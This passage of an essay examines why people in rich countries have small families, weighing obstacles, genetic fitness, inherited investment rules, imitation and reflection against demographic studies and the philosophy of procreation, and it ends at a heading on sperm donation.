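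Most real cases are less clear, because people disagree about what is necessary. Parents may consider a bedroom for each child essential, even though their own parents shared one with three siblings. Pritchett points out that people deciding on a child think about what parents in their position normally spend, rather than the least they could spend. His rough estimates assume that a child costs the same fraction of household income at every income level. A family earning $1,500 a year would then spend the equivalent of $5,250 on raising a child, and one earning $6,000 about $21,000, which is 3.5 years' income in both cases. If the assumption is right, a family can become four times as rich without finding children any easier to afford.

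Giving people money and counting births would not easily separate the two meanings, because a grant of $10,000 a year could change both couples' decisions. It would make a child possible for the poorer couple, and it would let the richer couple have one without giving up the larger flat. A grant that doesn't raise births is also hard to interpret. UNFPA says that one-off payments for a birth are mostly ineffective, which could mean that money is not the main obstacle or that the payments are too small. A payment of $5,000 would cover only six months of a child who costs $10,000 a year.

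A better test is what people would have to give up to have the child. We can reasonably say that circumstances prevented a couple from having a child if they would have lost their home, but a couple who would have lost only a yearly holiday made a choice, even if they disliked having to make it. Neither UNFPA nor Pew reports what respondents would have had to give up, so the shares who mention money are best read as upper limits on the shares whom a lack of money prevented from having a child.

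Not finding the right partner is similarly ambiguous. Someone who has looked for years without success has met an obstacle, but she may also have decided she would rather have no child than raise one alone or with a man she does not love. Few people would think this decision unreasonable. It shows that she wants a child as part of a certain kind of life, as did the Americans who expected children to make them less satisfied if their relationship was poor.

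### Lack of choice or shifting priorities

The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine found no change in policy or the economy that could account for much of the fall in American births since 2007. They suggested that the cause was instead "shifting priorities", with younger generations giving more weight to careers, leisure and the time they think each child needs, and less to having children or having several.

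If young people have the same wishes as before but face more obstacles, the number of children they want should stay level while births fall, widening the gap between the two. If their priorities have shifted, the number they want should fall too. UNFPA's survey cannot show which explanation is right, because it was a single survey and both predictions are about change over time.

The evidence suggests that young Americans' priorities are shifting, because the share of young women who want a child has fallen about as much as the share who intend to have one. In the Pew survey, 44% of the younger group also mentioned wanting to focus on other things, while 36% mentioned being unable to afford a child.

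UNFPA's case is stronger for older people. Among childless Americans over 50, more had once wanted children than had never wanted them. Shifting priorities alone would also not account for the people in many countries who want a second child and do not have one. Kanem's slogan goes too far in ruling out desire as a factor, but the obstacles she describes are real.

Obstacles can also change what people want. A woman who expects never to own a home may stop imagining a family, and after ten years she may truthfully say she does not want children. A survey would record a change in her priorities, even though high house prices caused it. If houses became cheap again, she might or might not go back to wanting children.

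Even with a generous allowance for circumstance, most of the gap between actual family size and the largest possible remains unexplained. In Germany, people want about 0.45 more children on average than the birth rate of 1.35 would give them. If the largest possible family has nine children, as in the earlier example, obstacles to having the children people want account for only about 6% of the 7.65-child gap. Many women could not safely have nine children, but with a maximum of five the share would still be only 12%. The rest could be due to circumstance only if easier child-rearing would make Germans want far more than two children, and these surveys give little reason to think it would.

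## Checking whether small families serve genetic fitness

On the fitness reading, a German couple who could raise five children but want only two may still leave as many descendants in the long run as they would with five. If natural selection shaped people to choose the family size that leaves the most descendants, they could do so unknowingly, as birds do when they lay a suitable number of eggs. Small families would then be no evidence that people have stopped serving evolution's target.

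### Why the most births need not leave the most descendants

The comparison with birds goes back to the ornithologist David Lack. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) explain in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* that biologists before him thought birds laid enough eggs to keep their species going. Lack replied that selection acts on individuals and favours the clutch size that gives a pair the most surviving young. If 90% of chicks survive in a brood of four, 70% in a brood of six and 40% in a brood of eight, the parents raise 3.6, 4.2 and 3.2 chicks on average, so the pairs that lay six eggs do best.

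Biologists have tested Lack's idea by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If birds already lay the best number of eggs, pairs with chicks added or taken away should raise fewer young than pairs left alone. Some experiments found this, but in others the pairs with extra chicks raised more young. Kestrels given extra chicks also raised more, but the larger broods shortened the parents' lives, so these parents left fewer offspring in total.

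In 1960, the economist Gary Becker developed a similar idea about human families, suggesting that richer parents may have fewer children because they prefer to spend more on each one. Biologists and economists both describe this as a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, but by "quality" economists usually mean a child's schooling or income, while biologists mean the child's chances of surviving and having children. A university degree may improve quality in the economists' sense without improving it in the biologists' sense.

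A small family leaves as many grandchildren as a large one only if its children have more children each. If one couple has two children and another has four, the first couple's children must have twice as many children each, on average. For example, if the four children have 1.8 children each, their parents have 7.2 grandchildren, and the two children would need to have 3.6 each to match that.

Large families had disadvantages before modern contraception. In *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, Lynch (2016) used two centuries of Icelandic family records and found that each additional sibling shortened a person's life on average. But a disadvantage to each child does not mean the parents would have gained by having fewer. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found many studies of farming populations in which women with more births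 lost a larger share of their children. Only one found that the women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat smaller families.

Extra siblings could be a greater disadvantage where children inherit land. In rural Ethiopia, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children if land passed through inheritance. Where the government had redistributed land, siblings made little difference. Even so, parents with property did not usually respond by having fewer children. They often had several and left most of the property to one, which Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder call "heirs and spares".

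### Richer people without larger families

If people turned their resources into descendants, the rich should have more children than the poor. In many earlier societies they did. Inca law set the number of wives a man could have based on his political rank, according to Kaplan and Lancaster (2003).

Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, argued that this pattern had reversed in modern urban societies, where people with more wealth, success or measured ability generally had fewer children. The only exceptions he found were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising, and he complained that his colleagues most often cited these people as evidence for their theories. He called the reversal the central theoretical problem for human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution. More recently, *Fertility Dynamics and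 Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that among 6,802 women in Chile born between 1961 and 1970, those in higher social positions had fewer children.

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, replied that the old link between status and reproduction still exists, but contraception and monogamy hide it. In a representative sample of French-Canadian men, he also found no correlation between a man's status and his number of children. He then used how often the men had sex to estimate how many children they could have fathered. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this estimate.

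His result supports the proxy reading but not the fitness reading. The men competed for status, and status brought them more sex, as it presumably had for their ancestors. But the sex no longer led to more children, and a pregnancy that a couple prevents contributes nothing to the next generation. Potential fertility is also a poor guide to what the men wanted, since a man who has a lot of sex may be careful to avoid fathering a child.

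Vining's evidence also does not refute the idea that small families serve genetic fitness. Rich parents with two children might invest so much in each that they end up with more grandchildren than poorer parents with four. Researchers have to count the grandchildren to find out.

### Counting grandchildren in New Mexico and Sweden

In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and three colleagues studied about 7,100 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether having a moderate number of children led to the most grandchildren. In *Does observed fertility maximize fitness among New Mexican men?* (1995), they reported that the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they did not have enough extra children to make up for having fewer siblings.

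The benefits of a better start may take more than one generation to show. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, therefore followed 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace 96% of the group and their registered descendants until the end of 2009, by which time some of the group had great-great-grandchildren.

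Growing up in a small family clearly helped people at school and at work. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more. If marks follow a bell curve, that difference would move an average pupil from ahead of 50% of the others to ahead of about 63%. People from small families were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Their children and grandchildren kept some of these advantages, though the effects generally weakened with each generation. The educational benefit of a small family was greatest when the parents had a high social position.

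The descendants of small families did not go on to have more children. Some generations were incomplete in 2009, so Goodman and colleagues also estimated how many more children each living descendant was likely to have, and weighted that number by the descendant's relatedness to the ancestor. A 25-year-old grandson expected to have 1.6 more children would add 1.6 × ¼ = 0.4 to his grandparent's total, while a 70-year-old daughter would add nothing. The sum over all living descendants was the ancestor's estimated long-term fitness.

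This total rose in almost a straight line with the number of children a person had, as did the numbers of grandchildren and great-grandchildren. A person with four children had about twice as many grandchildren as a person with two, because each child in the smaller family had about as many children as each child in the larger one. The line did not level off even for the largest families, and it was straight whether the person came from a high or a low social position. Members of the group averaged 1.7 children, far fewer than the number that would have left them the most descendants.

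Contrary to Vining's general pattern, men in this group whose parents had a high social position had more children than other men, mainly because fewer of them remained childless. But most of the group started their families in the 1940s and 1950s, which Vining had identified as an exception.

The Swedish records cannot show what would have happened if a particular couple had chosen to have more children. Researchers can add a chick to a kestrel's nest, but with humans they can only compare families that already differ. Couples with good health and helpful relatives may find it easier both to have four children and to give each a good start, which would hide some of the disadvantage of growing up in a large family. That hidden disadvantage would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Suppose a couple's two children would have 1.8 children each, making 3.6 grandchildren. If having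 two more siblings cut each child's average by a third, to 1.2, the couple would still have 4.8 grandchildren. Having four children would leave them with fewer grandchildren only if the cut were more than half.

### Ten generations in two Swiss parishes

Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023) looked much further ahead in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*. They used family records from Linthal and Elm, two parishes in the Swiss canton of Glarus, to study 2,230 people born between the late sixteenth century and the 1730s. They calculated from the family trees the expected share of each parish's gene pool in 1990, about ten generations later, that came from each person.

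People with more children made larger contributions. The table compares how well various measures explain the variation in long-term success in the two countries.

| Measure | Sweden, up to four generations | Switzerland, about ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life | Not reported | 13% |
| Number of children | 71% | 28% |
| Number of children who reached adulthood | Not reported | 32% |
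| Number of grandchildren | 94% | 57% |

The Swiss figures are lower partly because chance and migration had much longer to affect them. Of the people studied, 73% had no descendants in their parish's 1990 population. Many of these families had not died out, but their descendants had moved away and Young and colleagues did not count them.

Each child from a large family contributed slightly more to the later population than each child from a small one, the opposite of what we would expect if large families had spoiled their children's prospects. Siblings may have helped one another, or the parents of large families may have had more to give. Other historical studies disagree about whether there was a trade-off between family size and children's prospects. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, report one among Finns of the eighteenth and nineteenth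 centuries, but *Life-history tradeoffs in a historical population (1896–1939) undergoing rapid fertility decline* finds no evidence of one.

The Swiss parents lived long before modern contraception, and those who had any children typically had four, so we can learn little from their records about the choice between one child and two today. But their later descendants lived through industrialization and the introduction of mass schooling, and the advantage of having had more children was still visible in 1990.

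### Whether a small family could pay off later

A few people who think small families serve genetic fitness expect the benefit to come even later. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies of low fertility were theoretical accounts of how it could increase fitness in the long run, rather than studies of what people did. In these models, parents have fewer children and pass on more wealth, which eventually allows their descendants to have more children than other people do.

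The advantage in each generation could be small. A couple with two children starts with half as many descendants as a couple with four. If the first couple's descendants had 7% more children than the second's in every generation, they would catch up after about ten generations, or around 300 years, since 1.07¹⁰ is roughly 2.

At some point, however, the richer descendants must use their wealth to have more children. If they keep having two while the other family keeps having four, after three generations there will be 8 great-grandchildren in one family and 64 in the other. Goodman and colleagues found no sign that the wealth was leading to more children. People who had grown up in families of one or two children had slightly lower estimated fitness than people from families of seven or more. However, these estimates assume that Sweden's 2009 birth and death rates by age will continue to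 apply to everyone, so they would not capture an advantage that appeared only among later generations of the rich.

Another possibility, which Boone and Kessler suggested in 1999, is that wealth and status protect a family in rare disasters. Suppose a famine kills 60% of poor people and 20% of rich people. A rich couple with two children and a poor couple with four would then each have 1.6 surviving children on average. With any greater protection, the rich couple would have more. Sweden had no famine or invasion between 1915 and 2009, so the Uppsala records cannot be used to test this idea.

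But having more children also lowers the risk of leaving no descendants. If each child has a 50% chance of leaving none in the long run, independently of the others, a couple with four children have about a 6% chance of losing their whole line (0.5⁴), while a couple with two have a 25% chance. To be equally safe, the smaller family would have to halve the risk for each child. Wealth might make this possible in some disasters, such as a famine in which the rich can buy food, but it would help much less in others. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder mention this kind of hedging as a reason parents often have more children than they seem able to support.

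Neither possibility has been refuted, but both depend on benefits that nobody has yet observed. For now, the best estimate is that a couple who could raise four children but choose to have two give up about half of their genetic contribution. Genetic fitness therefore fails as a general explanation for small families, and it doesn't explain why some people choose to have no children.

### When rules for investing in children misfire

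If small families do not serve fitness, evolutionists have to explain why people shaped by natural selection choose them. In *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) argue that people inherited rules for investing in children that worked well for foragers but work badly in modern economies.

Hunting and gathering take a long time to learn. Hunter-gatherers eat more food than they produce until their late teens or later, and do not reach peak productivity at the hardest tasks until their mid-thirties. Parents who noticed which skills were useful, and supported their children while they learned them, would have left more descendants. There was also a natural limit to how much they could invest in each child. Most of their wealth was food, and a well-fed woman conceives more easily, so parents with more to eat also tended to have more babies.

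In modern economies people can earn far more by staying longer in education. Kaplan and Lancaster compare American men who went to graduate school with those whose schooling ended at the elementary level. In 1958 the first group's earnings were about 2.3 times the second's, and by 1990 the ratio was more than 3.5. Nearly all children now survive, so parents can expect their investment to last. A higher salary also doesn't help a woman conceive, whereas more food helped a hungry forager do so. Parents can keep spending more on each child without having more children.

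The number of children a couple can afford is their total budget for children divided by what they spend on each. With $600,000 to spend and $150,000 for each child, they can afford four. If their budget doubles to $1.2 million but they come to think that each child needs $600,000, they can afford only two, even though they care about their children's success as much as before.

This account correctly predicts the results from New Mexico and Sweden, where children from small families gained in education and income but did not have more children of their own. It explains childlessness less well. Kaplan and colleagues attribute much of it to delay, since people who spend longer in education and choose partners more carefully may start too late to have the family they want. They thought fertility below replacement was largely due to educated people waiting too long. That fits poorly with Fernandez-Villaverde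 and Norrick's finding that the recent decline is concentrated among less educated women.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder also find little evidence that parents before the modern fertility decline limited their families to give each child a better start, apart from avoiding births too close together. If they are right, today's parents are doing something largely new rather than taking an old strategy too far. People might also postpone children mainly to improve their own position, which would more easily explain why some never have any. In that case, the misfiring rule would be to seek status for oneself, and Pérusse's findings on French-Canadian men suggest that this desire is as strong as ever.

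### Copying people who have small families

Small families can also spread by imitation. People learn a lot by copying those they admire. This is often sensible, because a successful hunter probably has some habits worth learning, but the copier may not know which habits led to the success. If the most respected people in a town have two children and send both to university, their neighbours may copy the small families along with the schooling. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think modern parents seem to imitate how the most prestigious people invest in their children.

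A habit that spreads in this way can become common even though it leads to fewer births. Suppose a teacher passes on her preference for a small family to four people, her only child and three of her pupils. A mother of three who influences only her own children passes on her preference for a larger family to three people at most. The teacher's preference spreads faster, even though the mother leaves more copies of her genes.

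Imitation explains some facts that the investment account does not. The early fall in French births began when most people there were still peasants and few jobs required much schooling. Once small families are common among the educated, people who would gain little from extra schooling may copy them too, which could help explain the recent decline among poorer women. But imitation does not explain why admired people had small families in the first place. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* treats the origin and the spread of low fertility as separate problems, so changing returns to education may have started the decline in many places and imitation may have extended it.

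Both accounts count against the idea that people examined what evolution favoured and rejected it. A mother who pays for a tutor instead of having a third child may think carefully about money, but she is acting on a concern for her children's success that she has not questioned and that, on Kaplan's account, she inherited. Someone who has two children because everyone she respects has two may not have thought about the number at all. In both cases inherited tendencies still influence the choice, and they lead to fewer descendants because the surroundings have changed.

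Both accounts describe what most people do, so some people may still have small families because they reflected. Imitation could even make a few such people very influential. If some admired couples questioned whether they had a duty to have children and decided they did not, their neighbours could have copied their small families without hearing the reasons.

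## Checking whether the choice comes from reflection

The neighbours who copy an admired couple may still plan their two births with great care. This planning is deliberate, but it only determines how many children they have and when. To reflect, they would have to ask whether their wish for children is worth keeping.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people as having desires about their own desires. For example, a woman can long for a baby and wish she didn't want one.

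A choice that came from reflection should be fairly stable. Someone who has examined her reasons should not abandon the choice whenever she changes jobs or partners, and she should still endorse it years later. When she explains it, she might mention where the desire for children came from. If learning about that origin is what changes people's minds, those who learn more about it should change theirs more often than similar people who learn less.

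Each kind of evidence can mislead. A stubborn person can hold an unexamined view for life, and a thoughtful one can change her mind for good reasons. People also tend to defend choices they can no longer reverse.

### How plans change

*Changes in Family Size Intentions Across Young Adulthood* (Liefbroer, 2008) uses data from interviews with the same Dutch people, conducted up to six times over 18 years. At 26, women born in 1961 intended to have 2.42 children on average, and men 2.30. By 44, the women had 1.95 and the men 1.81. 42% of the women and 48% of the men had exactly the number they had intended at 26. Most of the others had fewer, but about one in seven had more.

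The changes were related to people's circumstances. At 20, people without a partner planned about as many children as married people did, but by 35 those without a partner planned only 1.4 children. People in their thirties who worked long hours also planned fewer. With births included, Liefbroer could statistically account for 71% of the variation in how people's plans changed with age.

That figure overstates how much events changed people's minds. Partners, education and work accounted for only 11%, and the rest came from adding the number of children people already had. Intended family size includes those children, so part of the link between births and plans is arithmetic. For example, a mother of three cannot report a total below three.

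Iacovou and Tavares (2010), in *Yearning, Learning and Conceding*, used two interviews six years apart to compare how many children British adults expected to have. Among those aged 18 to 24 at the first interview, 33% of men and 28% of women lowered their number, while 13% of men and 22% of women raised it. Among those aged 35 to 39, about nine in ten gave the same number both times. People tended to adjust their number towards their partner's, and those who had changed partners were more likely to raise theirs. Women with higher earnings were more likely to lower theirs.

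Having a first child led some people to expect more children and others to expect fewer. Iacovou and Tavares think that new parents learn how much they enjoy raising a child and how hard it is, which gives them a reason to reconsider. Their paper concludes that "many people simply change their minds" rather than give up children they still want. But a father who decides against a second child because the first year was exhausting has learned about parenthood, and he may never have asked why he wanted children.

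Expecting no children was one of the more stable answers. About 85% of the people who expected none still expected none six years later, while only about 65% of those who expected two children and did not yet have two still expected exactly two. The comparison favours the first group because that group included people who were nearly 40 or knew they were infertile. Everyone in it also already had the number of children they expected, whereas the others still needed a partner, good health and one or two births.

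Neither survey asked people how they had reached their decisions, so we cannot assume that reflection caused the changes that partners, age and births do not explain. Reflection may also have contributed to changes that followed such events. After a divorce, a woman may plan fewer children because she has lost the man she wanted them with, or because the divorce makes her ask whether she ever wanted them. In either case, the survey would record only that she planned fewer children.

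### What people think in hindsight

Regret offers another test, because someone who had thought a choice through should be less likely to wish she had chosen differently. Researchers have studied it most closely among women who had been sterilized. *Poststerilization regret* (Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues, 1999) followed 11,232 American women for up to 14 years after the operation. *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) and *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age* (Danvers and Evans, 2022) give more recent figures. For parents, *How many parents regret having children* (Piotrowski, 2021) surveyed 1,175 Poles and collected earlier results from the United States and Germany.

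| Group | What counted as regret | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US women who had the operation at 30 or younger | Expressing regret within 14 years | 20.3% | Hillis and colleagues |
| Those of them who had never given birth | The same | 6.3% | Hillis and colleagues |
| US women who had the operation after 30 | The same | 5.9% | Hillis and colleagues |
| US women after the operation, 2015–2019 | Having had it reversed or definitely wanting to | 10.2% | Danvers and Evans |
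| US women after the operation, 2022–2023 | Definitely or probably wanting it reversed | 21.3% | Chiang and colleagues |
| Polish parents aged 18–40 | Would choose a life without children | 13.6% | Piotrowski |
| US parents over 45 | Would have no children if starting again | 7% | Piotrowski, from Gallup |
| German parents | Fully agree they would not want children if choosing again | 8% | Piotrowski |

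Most women who have the operation are already mothers, so their regret is usually about not having another child. The 6.3% is the most relevant figure here because it covers women who had no children and chose an operation that made having any very difficult. If they had acted on a passing mood, their rate of regret should have been higher than the young mothers' rate, but it was much lower.

Chiang and colleagues found the opposite. In their surveys from 2006 to 2019, childless women were much more likely than mothers to want the operation reversed. But less than 1% of the women who had the operation were childless, perhaps about thirty people, so a few unusual cases could have had a large effect. A woman can also want a reversal without regretting the operation. She may have been right to avoid pregnancy at 25 and want a child with a new partner at 35.

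Healthcare also affects the figures on regret after sterilization. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 29% of women did not recall discussing any alternative with their doctor, and another in which a third of people who had read the official consent form still thought the operation was reversible. A woman who misunderstood the operation may regret it even if she had thought carefully about having children.

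Healio's *Few adults without biological children regret decision for permanent contraception* (2024) describes a survey of 400 Americans without biological children who had sought sterilization. About 150 had had the operation, and 99% of them strongly agreed that it was the right decision. Nearly half of the respondents had been turned down by several doctors before one agreed, which suggests that their wish was more than a whim. But the researchers recruited them through Reddit, TikTok and Facebook, and people who regretted the operation might well have left the groups that discussed it. Many may also have had it too recently to know how they would feel at 50.

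Parents' regret depends strongly on their circumstances. In Poland, 27% of single parents would choose a life without children, compared with 10% of married ones. The share was 21% among parents in a bad financial situation and 14% among those with no money problems. Parents who felt regret also had more symptoms of depression and had suffered more abuse and neglect as children. Some may have concluded that they never wanted a child, while others may want a less lonely or less exhausting life with the child they have.

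Most parents would have children again, but this does not show that they thought carefully beforehand. A mother who imagines a life without children is imagining a life without the daughter she now loves. Childless people's answers can change in the other direction. Liefbroer cites a study in which childless women past the usual age for having a baby played down the value of children and gave more weight to other goals. They did this more than mothers of similar age or younger childless women. Both parents and childless people may therefore be content because they have got used to their lives, rather than because they chose well.

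Evidence about older childfree people is thinner. Jennifer Watling Neal, who studies childfree adults in Michigan, has reported that those aged 70 and over expressed no more regret about their lives than parents of the same age. That regret concerned their lives as a whole, and someone can regret her career or marriage while being content to have had no children.

*Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults*, the Michigan study that Sotala cited, found that 34% of childfree people said they had decided in their teens and 32% in their twenties. In the 2023 *Replication and extensions* of that study, childfree people who had decided early were in their forties on average. The researchers treat this as evidence that early deciders don't often change their minds, because if many of them became parents, those who remained childfree should be younger.

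The average age is a weak test. If 100 people at each age from 20 to 69 had decided in their teens to have no children, and none had changed their minds, their average age would be 44.5. If half had instead become parents on turning 30, the average age of those still without children would be about 41. The researchers rightly say that only a study that follows the same people over time could show how many change their minds.

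### Whether longer schooling leads to reflection

Researchers rarely measure reflection, and education is an unreliable substitute for it. Schooling teaches people to question what they have taken for granted, and women with more education have fewer children in many countries. But people who stay in school longer also differ in family background, ambition and income, so their lower fertility may not come from reflection.

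Liefbroer's figures do not fit the idea that educated people want fewer children because they think more. At 25, Dutch people with a university education planned more children than those with only lower vocational training. Over the next ten years, the planned number fell by about 0.5 among women with degrees and by 0.4 among such men. Liefbroer suspects that the women found it especially hard to combine children with a career. If a habit of critical thought had put them off, it would be odd for them to have planned more children at 25 than less educated women did.

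A school reform in Norway allowed a better test. From 1960 to the early 1970s, municipalities raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times, so two girls born in the same year could face different requirements only because of where they lived. The economists Karin Monstad, Carol Propper and Kjell Salvanes used these differences in 2008 to estimate the effect of schooling on births. Women who had to stay in school longer had fewer births as teenagers and more in their twenties, and a smaller group delayed a first birth until 35 or later. The economists found no evidence that the women required to stay longer had fewer children in total or more often remained childless.

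This result is evidence against the idea that schooling in general turns people away from having children, but it is weak evidence about the effect of reflection. Studying mathematics and Norwegian for two more years from age 14 does not necessarily make anyone examine her wish for a baby. The reform also mainly affected girls who would otherwise have left school early, so we cannot infer from it what effect a university course in philosophy or biology has. Even if family size had fallen, the cause could have been better-paid work or a different choice of husband rather than reflection.

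In a more direct experiment, researchers would teach a random half of a group how parental desire probably evolved, then ask everyone several years later how many children they wanted and had. The researchers would need to check that people had believed the lesson, since the families in Burkina Faso who heard that child deaths had fallen did not change their estimates of the risk. Only the rejection reading predicts that the lesson would make people want fewer children.

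### Whether people can know what they are choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that even a very reflective person can choose to have a child in the way people usually think they should. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes the usual method as imagining life with and without a child and picking the one that seems better. In decision theory, this means multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total.

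Paul argues that a childless person cannot assign a value to having a child of her own because she cannot know what it is like until she has one, just as someone who has never seen colour cannot know what it is like to see red. Looking after a nephew is not similar enough. Having a child can also change what a person cares about most. A woman who now values her work above everything may value it less once she is a mother, so even if she could predict her future happiness perfectly, she would still have to decide whether to judge by her present values or her later ones. Paul concludes that she cannot rationally choose either to have a child or to remain childless by asking what parenthood would be like for her.

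The British surveys support part of this argument. If people could foresee what parenthood would be like, having a first child should seldom change how many more they expect to have, but Iacovou and Tavares found that some parents then expected more children and others expected fewer.

Several philosophers replied that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Elizabeth Harman argued that they can rely on what others tell them, so a woman can ask parents who resemble her whether they are glad they had children. Richard Pettigrew proposed treating the value of parenthood as another uncertainty in the decision. If a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −5, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. If she values a childless life at 4, she should have a child.

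Paul answers that deciding this way means letting other people's experiences replace one's own point of view. She imagines a person whose friends have all become vampires and recommend it. Their reports are sincere, but they come from beings who now enjoy drinking blood. The Polish figures have the same problem. Most parents would choose children again, but they are judging by values that parenthood may have given them.

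Elizabeth Barnes, writing as someone who did not want children, replied differently. A woman may accept that motherhood would make her happy and still refuse it because she does not want to become a person with the values it would give her. This seems reasonable, since a pacifist who learned that joining the army would make him love war would not have to enlist. The reply also shows how someone can make a reflective choice without knowing what she is missing.

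If Paul is even partly right, examining where the wish for children came from will not settle whether to have any. Someone who distrusts her longing because it evolved still needs another basis for her decision. Paul suggests that she could choose parenthood to discover who she would become, or turn it down because she does not want to find out. A person who only wanted to pass on her genes would not face this difficulty, since a child carries half of them whatever parenthood feels like. Philosophers have found the decision very puzzling, which suggests that few of them think genetic fitness is what matters.

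### Arguments for and against having children

David Benatar reached the most extreme conclusion in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), that it is always wrong to have a child. He compares a person existing with that same person never existing. If she exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, he argues, the absence of her pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of her pleasure is not bad, because nobody is missing out. So existence has a disadvantage that non-existence lacks.

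Many critics reject Benatar's distinction between absent pain and absent pleasure. If the absence of pain can be good when no one exists to benefit, it is hard to see why the absence of pleasure can't be bad when no one exists to miss it. Benatar replies that his view explains ordinary judgments, such as the belief that people have a duty not to create a child who would suffer terribly but no duty to create one who would be happy.

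Benatar also makes an evolutionary debunking argument. People generally rate their lives as good, but he thinks they are too optimistic. He argues that natural selection would favour such optimism because it discourages suicide and encourages reproduction. He therefore comes closer than anyone else considered here to the person imagined in the rejection reading. But he rejects having children because he thinks it harms them, and nothing in his argument suggests that he ever wanted to maximize his number of descendants.

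In *What Are Children For?* (2024), Anastasia Berg and Rachel Wiseman examine the same decision and are more favourable to parenthood, though they leave the choice to each reader. Ferner explains in *The Philosophy of Parenting* that they see people like Benatar as giving up on trying to improve human life. Berg describes raising a child as the most literal way to affirm human life, but in *The Point* she dismisses the idea of "a biological duty" to reproduce as "a piece of nonsense". She has thought hard about having children and had a daughter, yet she gives natural selection no authority over the choice.

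Religious opponents of contraception look for a purpose in human desire. In the encyclical *Humanae Vitae* (1968), Pope Paul VI taught that every act of marital sex must remain open to new life. But he allowed couples with serious reasons to avoid pregnancy by having sex only on infertile days, and his church honours priests and nuns who have no children. In the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, the school of Hillel held that a man had fulfilled the duty to procreate once he had a son and a daughter. Neither teaching requires people to have as many descendants as they can.

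Some conservative American Protestants, often called Quiverfull after a verse in Psalm 127, accept as many children as God sends. Their families can be nearly as large as a fitness maximizer would want. But they leave the number to God out of obedience, whereas a fitness maximizer would try to raise it, and would look for ways to have a ninth child after having eight.

A believer who asks what sexual desire is for, and changes her behaviour because of the answer, is examining the origin of a desire, just as Benatar is. Reflection can therefore lead people towards the purpose they believe they were made for, as well as away from it.

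Secular campaigners for higher birth rates mostly appeal to the interests of parents or of society. In *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* (2011), Bryan Caplan argued that parents wear themselves out on lessons and supervision that have little effect on how their children turn out. If they relaxed, each child would take less effort and they could enjoy having more of them. He also advised people to think about how many grown children they would like to have at 60, when the sleepless nights are over and the grandchildren visit. Caplan appeals to the desires that evolution gave people and treats the spread of genes as irrelevant.

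Malcolm and Simone Collins, who founded an American organization that promotes larger families, come closer to basing their choice on the number of descendants they will have. They calculated, as Julia Black reported in Insider in 2022, that if each of their descendants had at least eight children for eleven generations, the family would outnumber the present human population. The arithmetic is right, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. But each of those descendants would carry on average only 1/2,048 of Malcolm's genes, so together they would carry the equivalent of about 4.2 million copies of his genome. The Collinses also care a great deal about passing on their culture, which would matter little to someone who wanted only to spread genes. Apart from them and a few prolific sperm donors, it is hard to find anyone who treats having many descendants as a goal in itself.

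### Whether these people are typical

People who write books about whether to have children are a poor sample of the people who make that choice. Philosophers get credit for unusual arguments, and someone who finds the choice easy has little reason to write about it. Berg and one of her critics, the columnist Moira Donegan, disagree about how common uncertainty is. Berg and Wiseman wrote for people struggling to decide, and Berg reports that many such readers thanked them. Donegan replied that she knew no women like that, and that the childless women she knew were determined and principled. Each may be right about the people she knows.

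Ferner's summary of the book suggests that explicit reasoning about having children may be becoming more common because middle- and upper-income Americans increasingly accept that parenthood is not for everyone. People who would once have had children as a matter of course now have to decide. But some will decide by listing the drawbacks or waiting to see what their partner wants, without examining the desire behind their choice.

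People often explain their choice only by whether they want children. Among the 400 Americans who had sought permanent contraception, 96% gave not wanting children as a reason. The next most common reasons were fear of pregnancy or childbirth, at 70%, and the state of the world, at 68%. Neither the reasons Healio lists nor those in Pew's survey of childless adults include the evolutionary origin of parental desire. People who want children can give equally brief explanations. Ferner quotes a passage that he and the authors all admire from Torrey Peters's novel *Detransition, Baby*, in which a woman explains that she likes to hold children and smell a baby's hair.

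People who give such answers may still have reflected. A woman who considered where her longing came from and decided to keep it might still say only that she loves babies, and researchers seldom ask follow-up questions. But there is little sign that learning about evolution is the usual reason people decide against parenthood. A third of the childfree people in Michigan had decided in their teens, when few could have studied evolution closely.

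The people who have reasoned most openly also disagree. Benatar thinks nobody should have children, Berg thinks each person must decide, and Caplan thinks most people would enjoy having more children than they planned. If careful thought reliably weakened the wish for children, their conclusions should be more alike. None of them treats genetic fitness as a reason for having a child, and their arguments contain no sign that any of them dropped that reason after thinking about it.

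## Testing whether people value genes or children

Some choices separate spreading genes from raising children, so they can show which of the two people value, even if those people never write about their reasons. A sperm donor spreads his genes without raising the children, and an adoptive parent raises a child who isn't biologically hers. These choices are better evidence than an ordinary birth, which gives the parents both.

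### Why few men donate sperm

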